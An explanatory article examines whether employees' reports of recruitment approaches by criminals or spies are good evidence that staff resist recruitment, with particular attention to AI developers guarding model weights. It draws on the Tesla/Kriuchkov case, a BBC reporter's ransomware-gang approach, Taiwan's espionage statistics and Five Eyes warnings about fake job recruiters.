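# Reports of real recruitment approaches as evidence that staff resist recruitment

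## What is a recruitment approach, and why count the ones that staff report?

A recruitment approach is an attempt by an outsider, such as a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, to get an employee to pass on secrets, give access or do harm from inside. The employee may accept, refuse, or never notice what the approach was. Some employees tell their employer's security office, which then has a record of a real recruitment attempt. An employer with many such records may take them as evidence that its staff resist recruitment. The strength of that evidence matters to any organisation with something worth stealing, especially companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), some of which say they can protect their most valuable files even against their own staff.

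### Insiders and the people who recruit them

Security agencies use the word "insider" more widely than ordinary speech does, where it often means someone who is already a traitor. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, applies it to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, including vendors and repair staff. NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, adopted the same usage in May 2023. Until then it had called people insiders only if they exploited their access or meant to. It now calls everyone with access an insider, and keeps the term "insider threat" for those who intend to cause harm or are likely to. The wider sense is more useful here because most people an outsider contacts have not betrayed anyone at that point.

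When an approach succeeds, CISA calls the result a "collusive threat", meaning that one or more insiders are working with an outsider against the organisation. CISA says the outsiders are often cybercriminals who want help with fraud, espionage or intellectual property theft.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study by a US research organisation that draws on interviews with 32 experts, describes how recruiters approach staff. They begin by looking for someone with access who is vulnerable or influential in some way. They often meet that person through work, at a conference or online, with an attractive business or academic proposal. They don't have to say who they are, and they can fit the story to the listener. For example, they might talk about transparency to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or about a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is moving too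 fast. They can also disguise the payment, for instance as a fee for trying out a new product.

Recruiters can also use threats. RAND's examples range from a petty criminal who finds out where an employee lives to a state that arrests the employee's relatives. Some recruiters create grounds for a threat by persuading an employee to copy one apparently harmless file. They then explain that this was a serious offence and threaten to expose it unless the employee keeps helping.

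Resistance here means refusing a recruitment approach, whether it comes as an offer, a threat or a favour between friends. It does not cover spies who apply for jobs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mentioned both dangers in its filing to the US securities regulator before its stock market listing in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, the company wrote that people with false identities had sought jobs there, and warned separately that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on existing staff. Only the pressure on existing staff is a recruitment approach, because an impostor works for someone else from the start and has no loyalty to test.

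### Why one employee can be enough

An outsider would most like to get an AI developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models from 2023. The thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights.

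Passwords, encryption and locked doors only keep out people who lack permission, so they don't stop a recruited employee who has it. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting who can copy a model's weights. At the third of its five security levels, the first designed with insiders in mind, RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies, with several people approving each one. But someone still has to run and repair the system, and RAND describes how an outsider might manipulate staff into changing a network's configuration so that it opens a new link. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can also reveal some of the know-how behind a model without copying anything, in a brief conversation or by letting someone look at a screen.

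Outsiders are trying to recruit staff at AI companies. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of December 2026, which found that foreign spies were targeting the leading US AI companies more often and more aggressively. The investigation drew on court records and more than 20 interviews, and it named Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors alongside China. Constantin, citing a Financial Times report, writes that Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff.

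### The case for counting reports

An employer that claims its staff would refuse a bribe has little evidence to support the claim. A history without known betrayals is consistent with a loyal workforce, but equally consistent with one that nobody has seriously tried to recruit, or one in which somebody said yes and nobody found out. Employees who are asked what they would do will give the answer that anyone would give an employer. Staging fake bribes or threats would test the claim more directly, but it means deceiving or frightening staff, which raises legal and ethical objections. RAND lists occasional "integrity testing" among its measures for the fourth security level, but concedes that it is unclear how reliably such tests predict behavior.

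Real approaches avoid the difficulty. A hostile outsider makes a real offer or threat, so the employer can learn how staff respond without deceiving anyone. When a Russian visitor offered a Tesla employee money to plant malicious software and the employee told the company, Tesla learned something about that person's conduct that a questionnaire could not have shown. Collecting such reports also takes little extra effort, since an employer with a security office has good reason to run a reporting channel anyway.

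A count of reports is therefore a proxy for staff resistance to recruitment, which the employer cannot measure directly. The proxy is limited because the outsider chooses whom to approach, how hard and how often, and the employer sees only what staff decide to report. In a designed experiment, the employer would make those choices and see every result.

### From approach to record

Several steps separate an outsider's attempt from an entry in a security office's files, and cases can drop out at nearly every one.

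The outsider makes the approach, which may be a single message or months of friendly contact. People can therefore disagree about whether ten messages from a recruiter to the same engineer count as one approach or ten.

Next, the employee has to recognise the approach. *Protect Your Research* (2023), an Australian guidance booklet for academics, says that an approach from a foreign power may at first look exactly like normal networking or a request to collaborate. Its warning signs include unsolicited requests for an expert opinion and donations from foreign bodies, but researchers also receive both for innocent reasons. The government of Victoria, an Australian state, lists more personal signs in guidance for its employees, including inordinate interest in someone's work or social life, inappropriate gifts, and an introduction to a second person who shows the same curiosity.

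The employee also refuses or accepts the approach, and can do either without recognizing it. An engineer who deletes a recruiter's message as junk mail has refused an approach without knowing it. Another who writes a paid market analysis for a pleasant consultant may have unknowingly accepted one.

The employee then reports or stays silent. A contact report is an employee's notice to a security office of a contact that a rule covers or that seemed suspicious. The threshold for reporting is usually low. The Victorian Government asks for a report whenever contact with anyone seems suspicious, unusual or persistent, or becomes ongoing. James Cook University's *Foreign Contact Concern Report*, a form for staff of the Australian university, also covers people who seek information they do not need for their jobs, but exempts official meetings that leave a formal record. Staff give the foreign contact's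 name, relationship and citizenship and send the form to the university's Chief of Staff. *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), asks about contact with foreign intelligence in particular, including which service and which people were involved, when the contact happened and what kind it was. Clearance holders, people whom a government has approved for access to classified information, must make such reports. Most employees of private companies have no government clearance, and whether they report depends on their employer's rules and their own inclination.

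Finally, the security office records the report and checks it. A low threshold for reporting brings in many innocent contacts, so an unchecked count mixes attempts at espionage with awkward conversations at conferences. Not every report goes to the employer. ASIO, the Australian security service, tells people to go first to their own organisation's security manager, and to contact ASIO directly if they have no suitable contact there or the concern remains unresolved. An approach to someone at a small firm might therefore appear in the government's records but not in the firm's.

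### What an employer can see

If we leave aside whether the employee recognizes the approach, the employee's two decisions (refuse or accept, report or stay silent) produce four outcomes. An employee who accepts and also reports makes a partial report, which reveals some of the contact and hides the rest, such as payments or material already passed.

| What the employee did | Can the employer see it? |
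|---|---|
| Refused and reported | Yes |
| Refused and stayed silent (a silent refusal) | No |
| Accepted and stayed silent | No, unless monitoring or an investigation uncovers it |
| Accepted and made a partial report | Only the part that the employee chose to reveal |

An employee who refused a recruitment approach and one who is hiding some involvement can file the same report, describing a suspicious contact and claiming to have had no part in it. If an employee doesn't report an approach, the employer has no record of whether they refused or accepted. An employer with ten reports knows of ten contacts that somebody thought worth mentioning, but not how many other approaches its staff kept to themselves or how those ended.

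The resulting errors can make an employer look better or worse at resisting recruitment than it is. The expected number of reports is the number of approaches multiplied by the share that staff report. A company whose engineers routinely delete strange messages may resist recruitment very well but have almost no reports. Another company may have many reports simply because foreign services are interested in it.

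### Awareness, willingness to report, and resistance

People who cite contact reports as reassurance tend to run together three qualities of a workforce that can come apart.

Awareness is the ability to tell an approach from ordinary business. Employers can teach it. According to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), leading AI firms such as OpenAI now give staff counterintelligence training that covers "honeypots", agents who use seduction. A report made on suspicion is good evidence of awareness, because the employee must have thought something was wrong. A report required by a rule is weaker evidence, because the employee may have seen nothing odd in the contact.

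Willingness to report means that people who notice something will go to the trouble, and perhaps the embarrassment, of telling the security office. The evidence for this is also fairly direct, though the employer sees only those who were willing. To learn about the rest, RAND suggests that the security team mount mock attacks on its own staff and check whether they report them. Such a drill measures awareness and willingness together, but not how an employee would respond to a real offer of good money.

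Reports bear least directly on resistance, which is what the employer's claim was about. Security training also tends to skip it. ClearanceJobs' *Counterintelligence for the cleared community from the land down under* (2020) lists the four steps that an ASIO campaign taught to employees: recognise the suspicious profile, realise the potential threat, report it to a security manager, and remove the person from one's network. The last step, cutting off contact, is the closest to refusal. This order is sensible because an employee who reports early may never face a serious offer. But it also means that many reports will describe contacts that ended before anyone asked for anything, when there was not yet anything to resist.

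Resistance also depends on what the recruiter offers or threatens. RAND's account of recruitment includes both a stranger who offers $1,000 for a small favour and a state that kidnaps members of the target's family. An employee who promptly reports the stranger has provided good evidence of how they respond to such offers, but much less evidence of how they would respond if their family were kidnapped.

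## What happened when employees reported an approach?

In August 2020 an employee at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada told the company's security office that a visitor had offered him $500,000 to plant malicious software on its network. The case is unusually well documented because the employee kept meeting the visitor while the FBI recorded them.

Most of the details come from an FBI agent's sworn statement in the criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020). The complaint refers to Tesla only as "Victim Company A", but SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, confirmed after the arrest that the company was the target.

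### The Tesla case, from first message to sentence

Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, wrote to the employee on WhatsApp on 16 July 2020. The two had been in contact in 2016, and a mutual acquaintance had given Kriuchkov the employee's number. Kriuchkov said he would be travelling to the United States and would like to visit, so the employee had nothing to report yet. The employee invited him, as long as he came before 7 August.

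Kriuchkov landed in New York on 28 July on a tourist visa, bought a phone there, flew to San Francisco and drove to Nevada. He spent the first days of August with the employee and two of the employee's associates. He took them to Lake Tahoe in his rental car and paid for everything, saying he had won money gambling at his hotel. He avoided photographs, but reluctantly joined a group picture at sunset.

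On the evening of 3 August Kriuchkov took the employee out alone, and they drank in a bar until it closed. He put their two phones in a stack at arm's length and said the real reason for his trip was to see the employee. He said he worked for a "group" that paid employees to put malware (malicious software) into their employers' systems. The employee would bring the malware in on a thumb drive or open it from an email. The group would then flood Tesla's network with junk traffic to distract the security staff while the malware copied data out. Afterwards the group would threaten to publish the data unless Tesla paid a large ransom.

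The employee would get $500,000 for this, in cash or Bitcoin. Kriuchkov saw that the employee was hesitant and offered to add some of his own fee. He told the employee to think it over for a few days and not to tell anyone.

The employee told Tesla's security office, and Tesla told the FBI. The complaint doesn't date either report, but both must have come within four days of the offer, because by the afternoon of 7 August FBI agents were watching the employee meet Kriuchkov in a parked car at a Reno gas station and recording the conversation with the employee's consent. The employee let agents search his phone, and the WhatsApp messages matched his account. The FBI agent attributes the employee's cooperation to patriotism and a sense of obligation to the company, and says he had not asked for payment or help with immigration.

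The two men spent most of the next two weeks haggling. On 7 August the employee said he would need $1 million, with $50,000 in advance. On 17 August Kriuchkov got a member of the group on the phone. That person offered to put the money in escrow but would not release it until the job was done. The next day Kriuchkov said the group had agreed to the $1 million and cut his own fee to $250,000, but still refused to pay anything up front. He offered to make a video of himself promising the money, as a kind of contract. The employee would also have to describe Tesla's network so that the group could have the malware written specially for it.

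On 19 August the group relented and promised an advance of roughly $10,000 in Bitcoin, which it never paid. Two days later Kriuchkov said that the group was delaying the project because it was finishing another one that was expected to bring a large payout. He gave the employee a phone and told him to keep it in airplane mode until a contact known as "Kisa" sent him a smiley face.

Kriuchkov planned to leave Reno the next day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, the FBI contacted him and he drove overnight to Los Angeles, where he asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket out of the country. He was arrested on 22 August.

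He pleaded guilty in March 2021 to conspiring to damage a protected computer, which carried up to five years in prison. Butler Eagle's *Failed Tesla hack ends in Russian's expulsion* dates the sentencing to 24 May 2021. The judge sentenced him to ten months, which he had already served, and ordered him to repay about $14,825 for the hours Tesla had spent on the investigation. He was to stay in custody until he left the country. SecurityWeek reports that the judge noted the plot had not compromised Tesla's network.

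### How much was the offer, and who heard about it first?

Published accounts disagree on the amount and who proposed it. Fortune's *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021), an Associated Press story, says that Kriuchkov admitted offering $1 million. The judge put the offer at $500,000. According to the complaint, Kriuchkov offered $500,000 on 3 August, the employee demanded $1 million four days later, and the group accepted that demand by 18 August.

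The lower figure is the better one for judging resistance, because it is what the employee had heard when he decided to report. He was working with the FBI by the time the price doubled, so his haggling is no sign that he was tempted. The complaint doesn't say whether agents suggested the demand, though it says they coached him on at least one other point, the Bitcoin wallet. Anyone who heard the recordings without knowing that he had reported the approach would probably conclude that he was negotiating a price for his cooperation.

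The sources also disagree about whom the employee told first. Pressman (2020), in *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions*, wrote that he called the FBI himself. The complaint says that he went to the company's security office. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* says the same and adds that the company "promptly contacted the FBI". This matters for counting reports, because one made directly to the police may never reach the employer's files.

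### Kriuchkov's claims about other insiders

Kriuchkov's recorded claims about other companies make the Tesla case harder to generalise from. He named several earlier targets and said that an employee at each had installed the malware for the group. To ease the Tesla employee's fear of getting caught, he said that the oldest of these projects was three and a half years old and that the insider still worked at the company. He also said the group could make the attack look like the work of a colleague, if there was someone the employee wanted to "teach a lesson".

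He said that he had taken part in two projects, and that one company had paid $4 million after the group initially demanded $6 million. He also admitted that one project had failed because of the employee the group had recruited, though the complaint doesn't say whether that person backed out, made a mistake or told someone.

Kriuchkov had reason to exaggerate because he was trying to persuade a nervous man that the job was safe, and the complaint reports his claims without confirming them. If his claims are true, the group had found willing employees at several companies before it approached one who reported it, and at least one of those companies still employed its insider. That company could truthfully have said that it knew of no employee who had ever taken a bribe from hackers.

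Even if Kriuchkov made all of it up, the case is evidence about only one employee. The group sent someone who already knew him, spoke his language and could pass as a friend on holiday, rather than picking a name at random from Tesla's staff. These advantages make his refusal somewhat more impressive than a refusal to a stranger would be, but we can still infer little from it about how his colleagues would have responded to the same offer.

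### A stranger's offer to a BBC reporter

Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, had no such connection with the people who tried to recruit him. In *'You'll never need to work again'*, he describes an unsolicited message he received in July 2025 on Signal, an encrypted chat app. Someone using the name "Syndicate" offered him 15% of any ransom payment in return for access to his work computer.

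After taking advice from a senior BBC editor, Tidy played along to see how such deals work. Syndicate raised the offer to 25% and estimated that the gang could demand tens of millions. It also offered a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000, as a guarantee. Syndicate claimed to be a "reach out manager" for Medusa, a criminal operation that lets affiliates use its ransomware (malware for extorting money from organisations). When Tidy asked for proof, Syndicate sent him the address of Medusa's site on the dark web and invited him to get in touch through the gang's messaging account. This suggests a link to Medusa, but Tidy never learned who he was talking to.

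After three days Syndicate wanted Tidy to run a piece of code on his laptop and report the result. It was a Sunday, and Tidy stalled, planning to talk to the BBC's information security team the next morning. Before he could, the recruiters lost patience, and his phone began to fill with requests to approve a login to his BBC account, about one a minute. Attackers use this known trick in the hope that the victim will eventually press "accept" by mistake or to make the requests stop. Tidy called the security team, which disconnected him from all BBC systems as a precaution. That evening the gang apologised, said it had been "testing" the login page and told him that the deal was still open. He didn't answer, and a few days later Syndicate's account was gone.

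Tidy told his editor about the approach before he began to play along. The security team, which would keep any count of contact reports, found out about three days later, and only because the approach had turned into an attack. Otherwise it would presumably have heard on the Monday. The delay is no criticism of Tidy, who was working on a story with his editor's knowledge. But he is a poor guide to what other BBC staff would do, because a reporter who covers cybercrime recognises such an offer at once and has a professional reason to tell people about it. He also had little to sell, because he lacked the high-level access the gang seemed to expect.

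Syndicate told Tidy much the same story as Kriuchkov had told in Reno. It said that the gang had often struck deals with insiders and that he would be surprised how many employees were willing. It named a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider as examples. This is sales talk again, and Tidy reports no confirmation of it. Insiders of this kind do exist, though. A few days before the first message, an IT worker was reported arrested in Brazil for selling his login details to hackers, in a case police linked to a $100 million loss.

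### Offers disguised as consultancy

Both of those offers were openly criminal, but others look like ordinary freelance work. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, published in June 2026 by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes two approaches to ICIJ's own reporters. Suspicious messages began to arrive after ICIJ published an investigation into how Beijing pursues its critics abroad.

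One message came from a supposed risk consultancy in Singapore. The sender, "William Harrison", offered $300 per analytical article, with "unlimited bonuses" for quality, but didn't say what the articles should be about. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his profile showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. The other message came from "Gregory Thompson", at a firm that claimed to be in New York. He wanted advice on China's repression of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority, and later sent a link to a document he hoped the reporter would help fill out.

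The second of these may not have been a recruitment approach. The link resembled others that Chinese state-backed hackers had sent to activists and Taiwanese officials to steal their files, so "Thompson" may have been more interested in getting the recipient to click it than in hiring a consultant. ICIJ ties both messages to a warning that five Western governments had just issued about fake recruiters working for Chinese military intelligence, but it offers no proof of who sent them. It also doesn't say how soon the reporters told anyone, or whether a security office was involved. The reporters' suspicion shows awareness, but it is weaker evidence of resistance, because $300 for an article is a small temptation and nobody had yet asked for a secret.

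A Chinese case shows how far a disguised approach can go before the employee sees through it. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026) relays the account of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, which nobody outside the ministry can check. A researcher surnamed Zhang had worked on a classified project during his doctorate, then took a post at a foreign university. There he met a man who called himself a project manager at an investment consultancy. The man gave him dinners, gifts and trips, praised his talent and signed him up as a paid adviser on academic topics.

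When the man learned that Zhang was about to join a defence institute in China, he introduced a colleague, supposedly the firm's representative there. The Victorian Government's guidance lists such an introduction to a second curious person as a warning sign. The pair's questions drifted towards classified work, and Zhang passed on some internal information from his doctoral years. He became suspicious only after he was back in China, when they asked about the core components of a piece of equipment. He changed the subject, refused to cooperate further and waited until they gave up.

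Zhang told his employer even later, during a routine one-to-one conversation at work. The ministry says that the two men were intelligence officers, and that it chose not to prosecute because Zhang had come forward, had not known who they were and had caused no serious harm. It also mentions his repeated counter-espionage training. If the account is accurate, the training helped him recognise the approach, but he reported it only after the contact had ended and some information had been passed on. An employer that didn't hold such conversations might never have heard about it.

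### An advertisement for "technical talent"

A case can also end well for a company without providing much evidence about its staff. In 2012 two Chinese businessmen tried to buy the formula for a type of glass insulation from inside Pittsburgh Corning's plant in Sedalia, Missouri, which had about 200 employees. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Sedalia Plant* (2012) describes the events. In June one of the men, Ji Li Huang, and two associates met a plant employee, who discussed the production process in general terms but disclosed nothing proprietary. A few days later another employee reported Huang and an associate for trespassing. They had allegedly been filming with a phone and asking staff specific questions about the product.

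In July the local newspaper ran an advertisement for "technical talent" with experience at the company to lead the building of a similar factory in Asia. A source working with the FBI answered it and pretended to be willing to steal documents. An associate of Huang's agreed to pay $100,000, and FBI agents arrested the two businessmen after they turned up with the first instalment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Business Owner, Employee Plead Guilty, Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets*, Huang received 18 months in prison and a $250,000 fine.

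The report described in the releases was about trespassing, and the $100,000 went to someone who was already cooperating with the FBI when he answered the advertisement. His conduct in the sting is therefore not evidence that an employee turned down a bribe, or of how one would respond to a real offer. The advertisement may have reached many of the plant's 200 staff, and some may have read it and ignored it. Whether they recognized its purpose, disliked the idea or just didn't want to move to Asia, the company would have had no reason to hear about it.

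### What Taiwan's 87% means

Single cases can't show how common reporting is, but Taiwan's defence ministry has published a figure that looks more like a rate. In April 2025 it told lawmakers that service members had reported 87.5% of the Chinese agents the authorities caught, after those agents tried to lure them, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The ministry offered the figure as evidence that counterintelligence training works.

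Other reports give different versions of the statistic. Another Taipei Times article (2025) quotes the defence minister, Wellington Koo, as saying that tips from within the military exposed 87% of espionage cases. TVBS News' *Taiwan monitors rise in China's gray zone harassment* (2025) gives the figure as 87% of detected operations. A tip from within the military could come from a soldier who noticed a colleague acting strangely, rather than from one who refused an approach.

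On any of these wordings, the figure is a share of the spies whom Taiwan detected, not a reporting rate, which would be the share of all approaches that troops reported. The two can be very different because a recruiter usually tries more than one person, and a single report may be enough to expose him. For example, if an agent approaches ten soldiers and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The real numbers are unknown, but an army with a low reporting rate could produce Taiwan's statistic.

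In one of the ministry's own cases, some troops reported a recruiter while others appear to have worked with her network. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2024) announced in October 2024 that troops and security agencies had reported a woman surnamed Lee, who was using loans to recruit serving and former soldiers. Their reports, made between October 2023 and March 2024, helped investigators break up her network. But in February 2025, eight military personnel went to prison for working with what appears to be the same network, the Taipei Times reports. Seven were on active duty, including three military police and a presidential guard. The recruiters had got them to film themselves in their units with Chinese flags, pledging allegiance to Beijing, and some also faced charges of leaking confidential information.

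Some soldiers reported the recruiting, and at least eight took part. We know more about this case than most, where only one employee's response is public, but we still don't know whether others turned Lee down and said nothing. Koo cited the case as proof that the military's security education was working. The soldiers' reports support that claim for awareness and willingness to report, but the eight convictions are evidence against the claim that staff resist recruitment.

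Reports from troops have also come too late to prevent harm. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2025) described a voluntary report in July 2023 about a civilian who was inducing personnel to obtain classified information. Some information had already leaked, so the armed forces had to change or cancel plans. In another case, the ministry (2024) said that troops had reported a discharged private's recruiting in July 2023, and investigators took it to prosecutors thirteen months later, in August 2024. Not all cases start with a report. In November 2025 the ministry (2025) said that its internal screening had picked up suspicious behaviour by a major.

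The 87% should be read alongside TVBS News's report that 95 of the 159 people Taiwan has indicted for spying since 2020 were serving or former members of the military. The military therefore accounts for most of the accused as well as most of the tips. Both can be true because China concentrates its recruiting on the military, and a force that receives many approaches will have both more people who report them and more who accept.

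### How the cases compare

The table leaves out Pittsburgh Corning, where the only person known to have received the bribe offer was already working with the FBI.

| Case | How explicit was the offer? | Did they know each other? | When did a security office hear? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2020 | Friendly contact for 18 days, then $500,000 to plant malware | Yes, from 2016 | Within four days of the offer | Arrest, guilty plea, deportation |
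| BBC, 2025 | A share of a ransom, in the first message | No | After about three days; an editor knew earlier | BBC cut off his access; recruiter disappeared |
| ICIJ, public in 2026 | Paid articles and advice | Apparently not | ICIJ does not say | ICIJ published the story |
| Chinese defence institute, public in 2026 | Paid consultancy that drifted towards secrets | Yes, after long cultivation | After the contact had ended | Investigation, no prosecution |
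| Lee network, Taiwan, 2023–24 | Recruitment under cover of loans | Accounts do not say | From October 2023; delay unknown | Network broken up, eight in prison |

Both quick reports followed unmistakable offers. Tesla's employee reported within four days of learning that there was anything to report, and Tidy knew from the first line. Zhang had no clear sign of recruitment until the questions turned to equipment, and by then he had been a paid adviser for some time. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the simple explanation is that people can't report what they haven't noticed. The most impressive cases of prompt reporting are therefore mostly evidence about blunt criminal bribery, and a weak guide to how the same people would handle a slow, flattering approach from an intelligence service.

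Personal ties had no consistent effect. The Tesla employee already knew Kriuchkov, so welcomed him warmly and went with him to Lake Tahoe, but still reported him. Zhang gave information away partly out of regard for a personal relationship.

### Why these cases became public

For the public to learn of an approach, the employee has to report it, the employer usually has to tell the authorities, and somebody has to decide to publish it. Companies often have little to gain from telling the authorities. When Kriuchkov pleaded guilty, a senior Justice Department official stressed "the importance of companies coming forward to law enforcement", which suggests that some do not. The complaint does not name Tesla, and the public might never have known for certain that it was the company involved if Musk had not confirmed it.

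Prosecutors also need someone to arrest, and a recruiter who stays abroad and uses a false name will rarely appear in an American court file. Kriuchkov could be arrested because he flew to the United States, where he met his target in person and was recorded for two weeks. The two Western cases here without an arrest, those of Tidy and ICIJ, became public because the people approached were journalists, who could report the approaches themselves. An engineer at a chip company who received the same messages would have no such outlet, and the employer might prefer to keep the approach private. None of the cases here comes from an AI developer.

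Governments choose their examples too. The Justice Department wanted companies to call the FBI, the Taiwanese ministry was defending its training before lawmakers, and China's security ministry had an interest in showing that people who confess early go free. These motives don't make the accounts false, but a case in which an employee reported promptly and nobody came to harm is better publicity for all three than a report that led nowhere.

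When an employee reports an approach and the company quietly blocks the recruiter, there is no public record, so prompt reporting may be much more common than the few famous cases suggest. The published cases also leave out employees who refused without telling anyone and those who accepted and were never detected, so nobody can calculate from them what share of employees would refuse.

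## How do fake recruiters work, and what have MI5 and the FBI warned of?

Security agencies know of far more approaches than reach a court or a newspaper. In October 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese spies had tried to contact more than 20,000 people in the United Kingdom online, according to The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale*. Most official warnings in recent years describe versions of one method, in which an intelligence service hides behind a cover company (a fake consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm) and offers people paid work that gradually turns into espionage.

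### From job advertisement to payment

The fullest public description of the method is the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a bulletin of 3 June 2026 about Chinese military intelligence. The FBI issued it jointly with MI5 and the security services of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* calls this their first joint bulletin of its kind. It divides recruitment into five steps:

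1. Recruiters advertise for a foreign policy or defence analyst on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. They rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information, and then start making contact.
2. Some applicants have an online interview. The interviewer conceals his or her identity and may ask about contacts in government, or ask members of the armed forces about their unit, base or ship.
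3. The applicant writes a trial report on a subject such as trade, China's relations with another country, or defence in the Indo-Pacific.
4. The recruiter says that the client needs more privileged information for any further reports. At some point the recruiter usually moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app.
5. The recruit receives between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, with more on offer for more sensitive material. The money may come through PayPal, Western Union or cryptocurrency, often from the account of somebody the recruit has never met.

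Recruiters used to write to their targets directly, usually on LinkedIn. The Record identifies their shift to advertisements as the new element. The target now makes contact first, so an employee who had answered an advertisement could truthfully tell a security officer that no stranger had approached them.

Payment comes last in the list but can start earlier. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, which adds Canadian advice to the bulletin, describes recruits writing reports for money at the testing stage. It also warns that recruiters may never admit whom they work for, so that the recruit can plausibly deny knowing. Some people may therefore sell information to a foreign intelligence service for quite a while without being told who is buying it.

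### When would a reasonable person notice?

Little about the advertisement would alarm someone without training. NCSC's *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025), a notice from the US government's counterintelligence centre, lists early signs such as high pay for flexible remote work, heavy flattery, pressure to leave the networking site for a more secure channel, and a hiring process that takes weeks rather than months. But plenty of private employers also hire within weeks, and people who need a job are inclined to believe praise.

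The interview doesn't make a fake recruiter much easier to spot. A sailor has reason to be wary of a consultant who asks which ship he serves on, but any policy consultancy might want to know whom an applicant knows in government, and real employers also set writing tests.

The request for privileged information is much harder to explain innocently, so a reasonable person would probably first recognise the approach here. By then the applicant has sent a résumé, perhaps sat through an interview, and written at least one report. According to a case study in the *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, an announcement by New Zealand's security service (NZSIS), by the time candidates realise something is wrong, they have often already shared information they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Zhang, the Chinese defence researcher, had much the same experience with the countries reversed, and grew suspicious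 only when his "consultants" asked about equipment.

Early reports are therefore likely to be rare. Anyone fooled by a fake advertisement has nothing to report until the recruiter asks for secrets. People who see through it scroll past, and few will think it worth telling anyone about a job they never applied for. The FBI asks people to report suspicious postings to it and to their employer's security officers, according to Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025).

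By the time the client asks for secrets, reporting the approach is awkward, because the employee has to admit to having looked for outside work and perhaps to having taken money for it. NCSC tells serving federal employees to get permission in advance for all outside employment, including gig work, so anyone who didn't would also be reporting their own breach. An employee who breaks off contact at this stage deserves credit for refusing the most important request. But the security office will hear of such refusals late, if at all, and mainly from people who have already given the recruiter something.

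### The official warnings, in order

MI5 began its main public campaign, Think Before You Link, in April 2021. CPNI, the MI5 body that later became NPSA, designed it to protect people from fake profiles on networking sites. The campaign's four instructions, listed in BBC News' *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets*, are the same as those in the ASIO campaign. MI5 didn't name a site, but the BBC learned that it meant LinkedIn, where a Chinese recruiter had first contacted the former CIA officer Kevin Mallory. One worry was that a spy who connected with one employee would look like a mutual acquaintance to the next employee. The UK Government's *New app to counter malicious approaches online* describes an app that the government added in May 2022 to help users check whether a profile is fake.

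The US notice of 8 April 2025 responded to a sudden increase in job-seekers. Defense One's *Spies from China, elsewhere are wooing current and former feds, agencies warn* reported that, by one count, the Trump administration had announced plans to cut more than 280,000 federal workers. The notice says that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, were posing as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks to recruit current and former officials, but it does not say how many people they had approached. It tells people who think they have been targeted to contact the FBI. This makes sense for former officials, who may no longer have a security office to tell. Their reports would not appear in their former agency's count, though they may know secrets that the agency still needs to protect.

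On 18 November 2025 MI5 sent an alert to members of both Houses of Parliament and their staff. The Speaker's accompanying letter described "outreach at scale" on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, according to Hui's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (2025). MI5 named the LinkedIn profiles of Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. The Independent's *We will not tolerate ‘covert’ interference, says minister amid China spying risk* (2025) identifies their firms as BR-YR Executive Search and Internship Union. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told the House of Commons that the targets also included economists, think-tank employees and geopolitical consultants, and that China had "a low threshold" for what information it considered valuable, according to Hansard's *China Espionage* (2025).

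The two profiles were apparently genuine. The UK Government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* describes them as "believed to be legitimate headhunters" working for Chinese intelligence officials. This is a problem for training that teaches staff to look for stolen photographs and invented names, because an employee who checked such a recruiter carefully might find a real person with a real business and feel reassured.

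The FBI's office in Atlanta repeated much of the American advice in December 2025. Sahara Reporters' *FBI Warns U.S. Government Employees About Fake Job Offers* (2025) quotes its list of warning signs, which adds recruiters who know too much about the target's personal life and recruiters who offer to arrange visas or pay for hotels and travel. The Five Eyes bulletin followed six months later, and The Record reports that the recruiters had by then placed thousands of advertisements.

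### Cover companies that investigators exposed

The agencies publish few details about particular cover companies. Before the 2026 seizures, the best source of such details was the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that searches public internet records for these companies.

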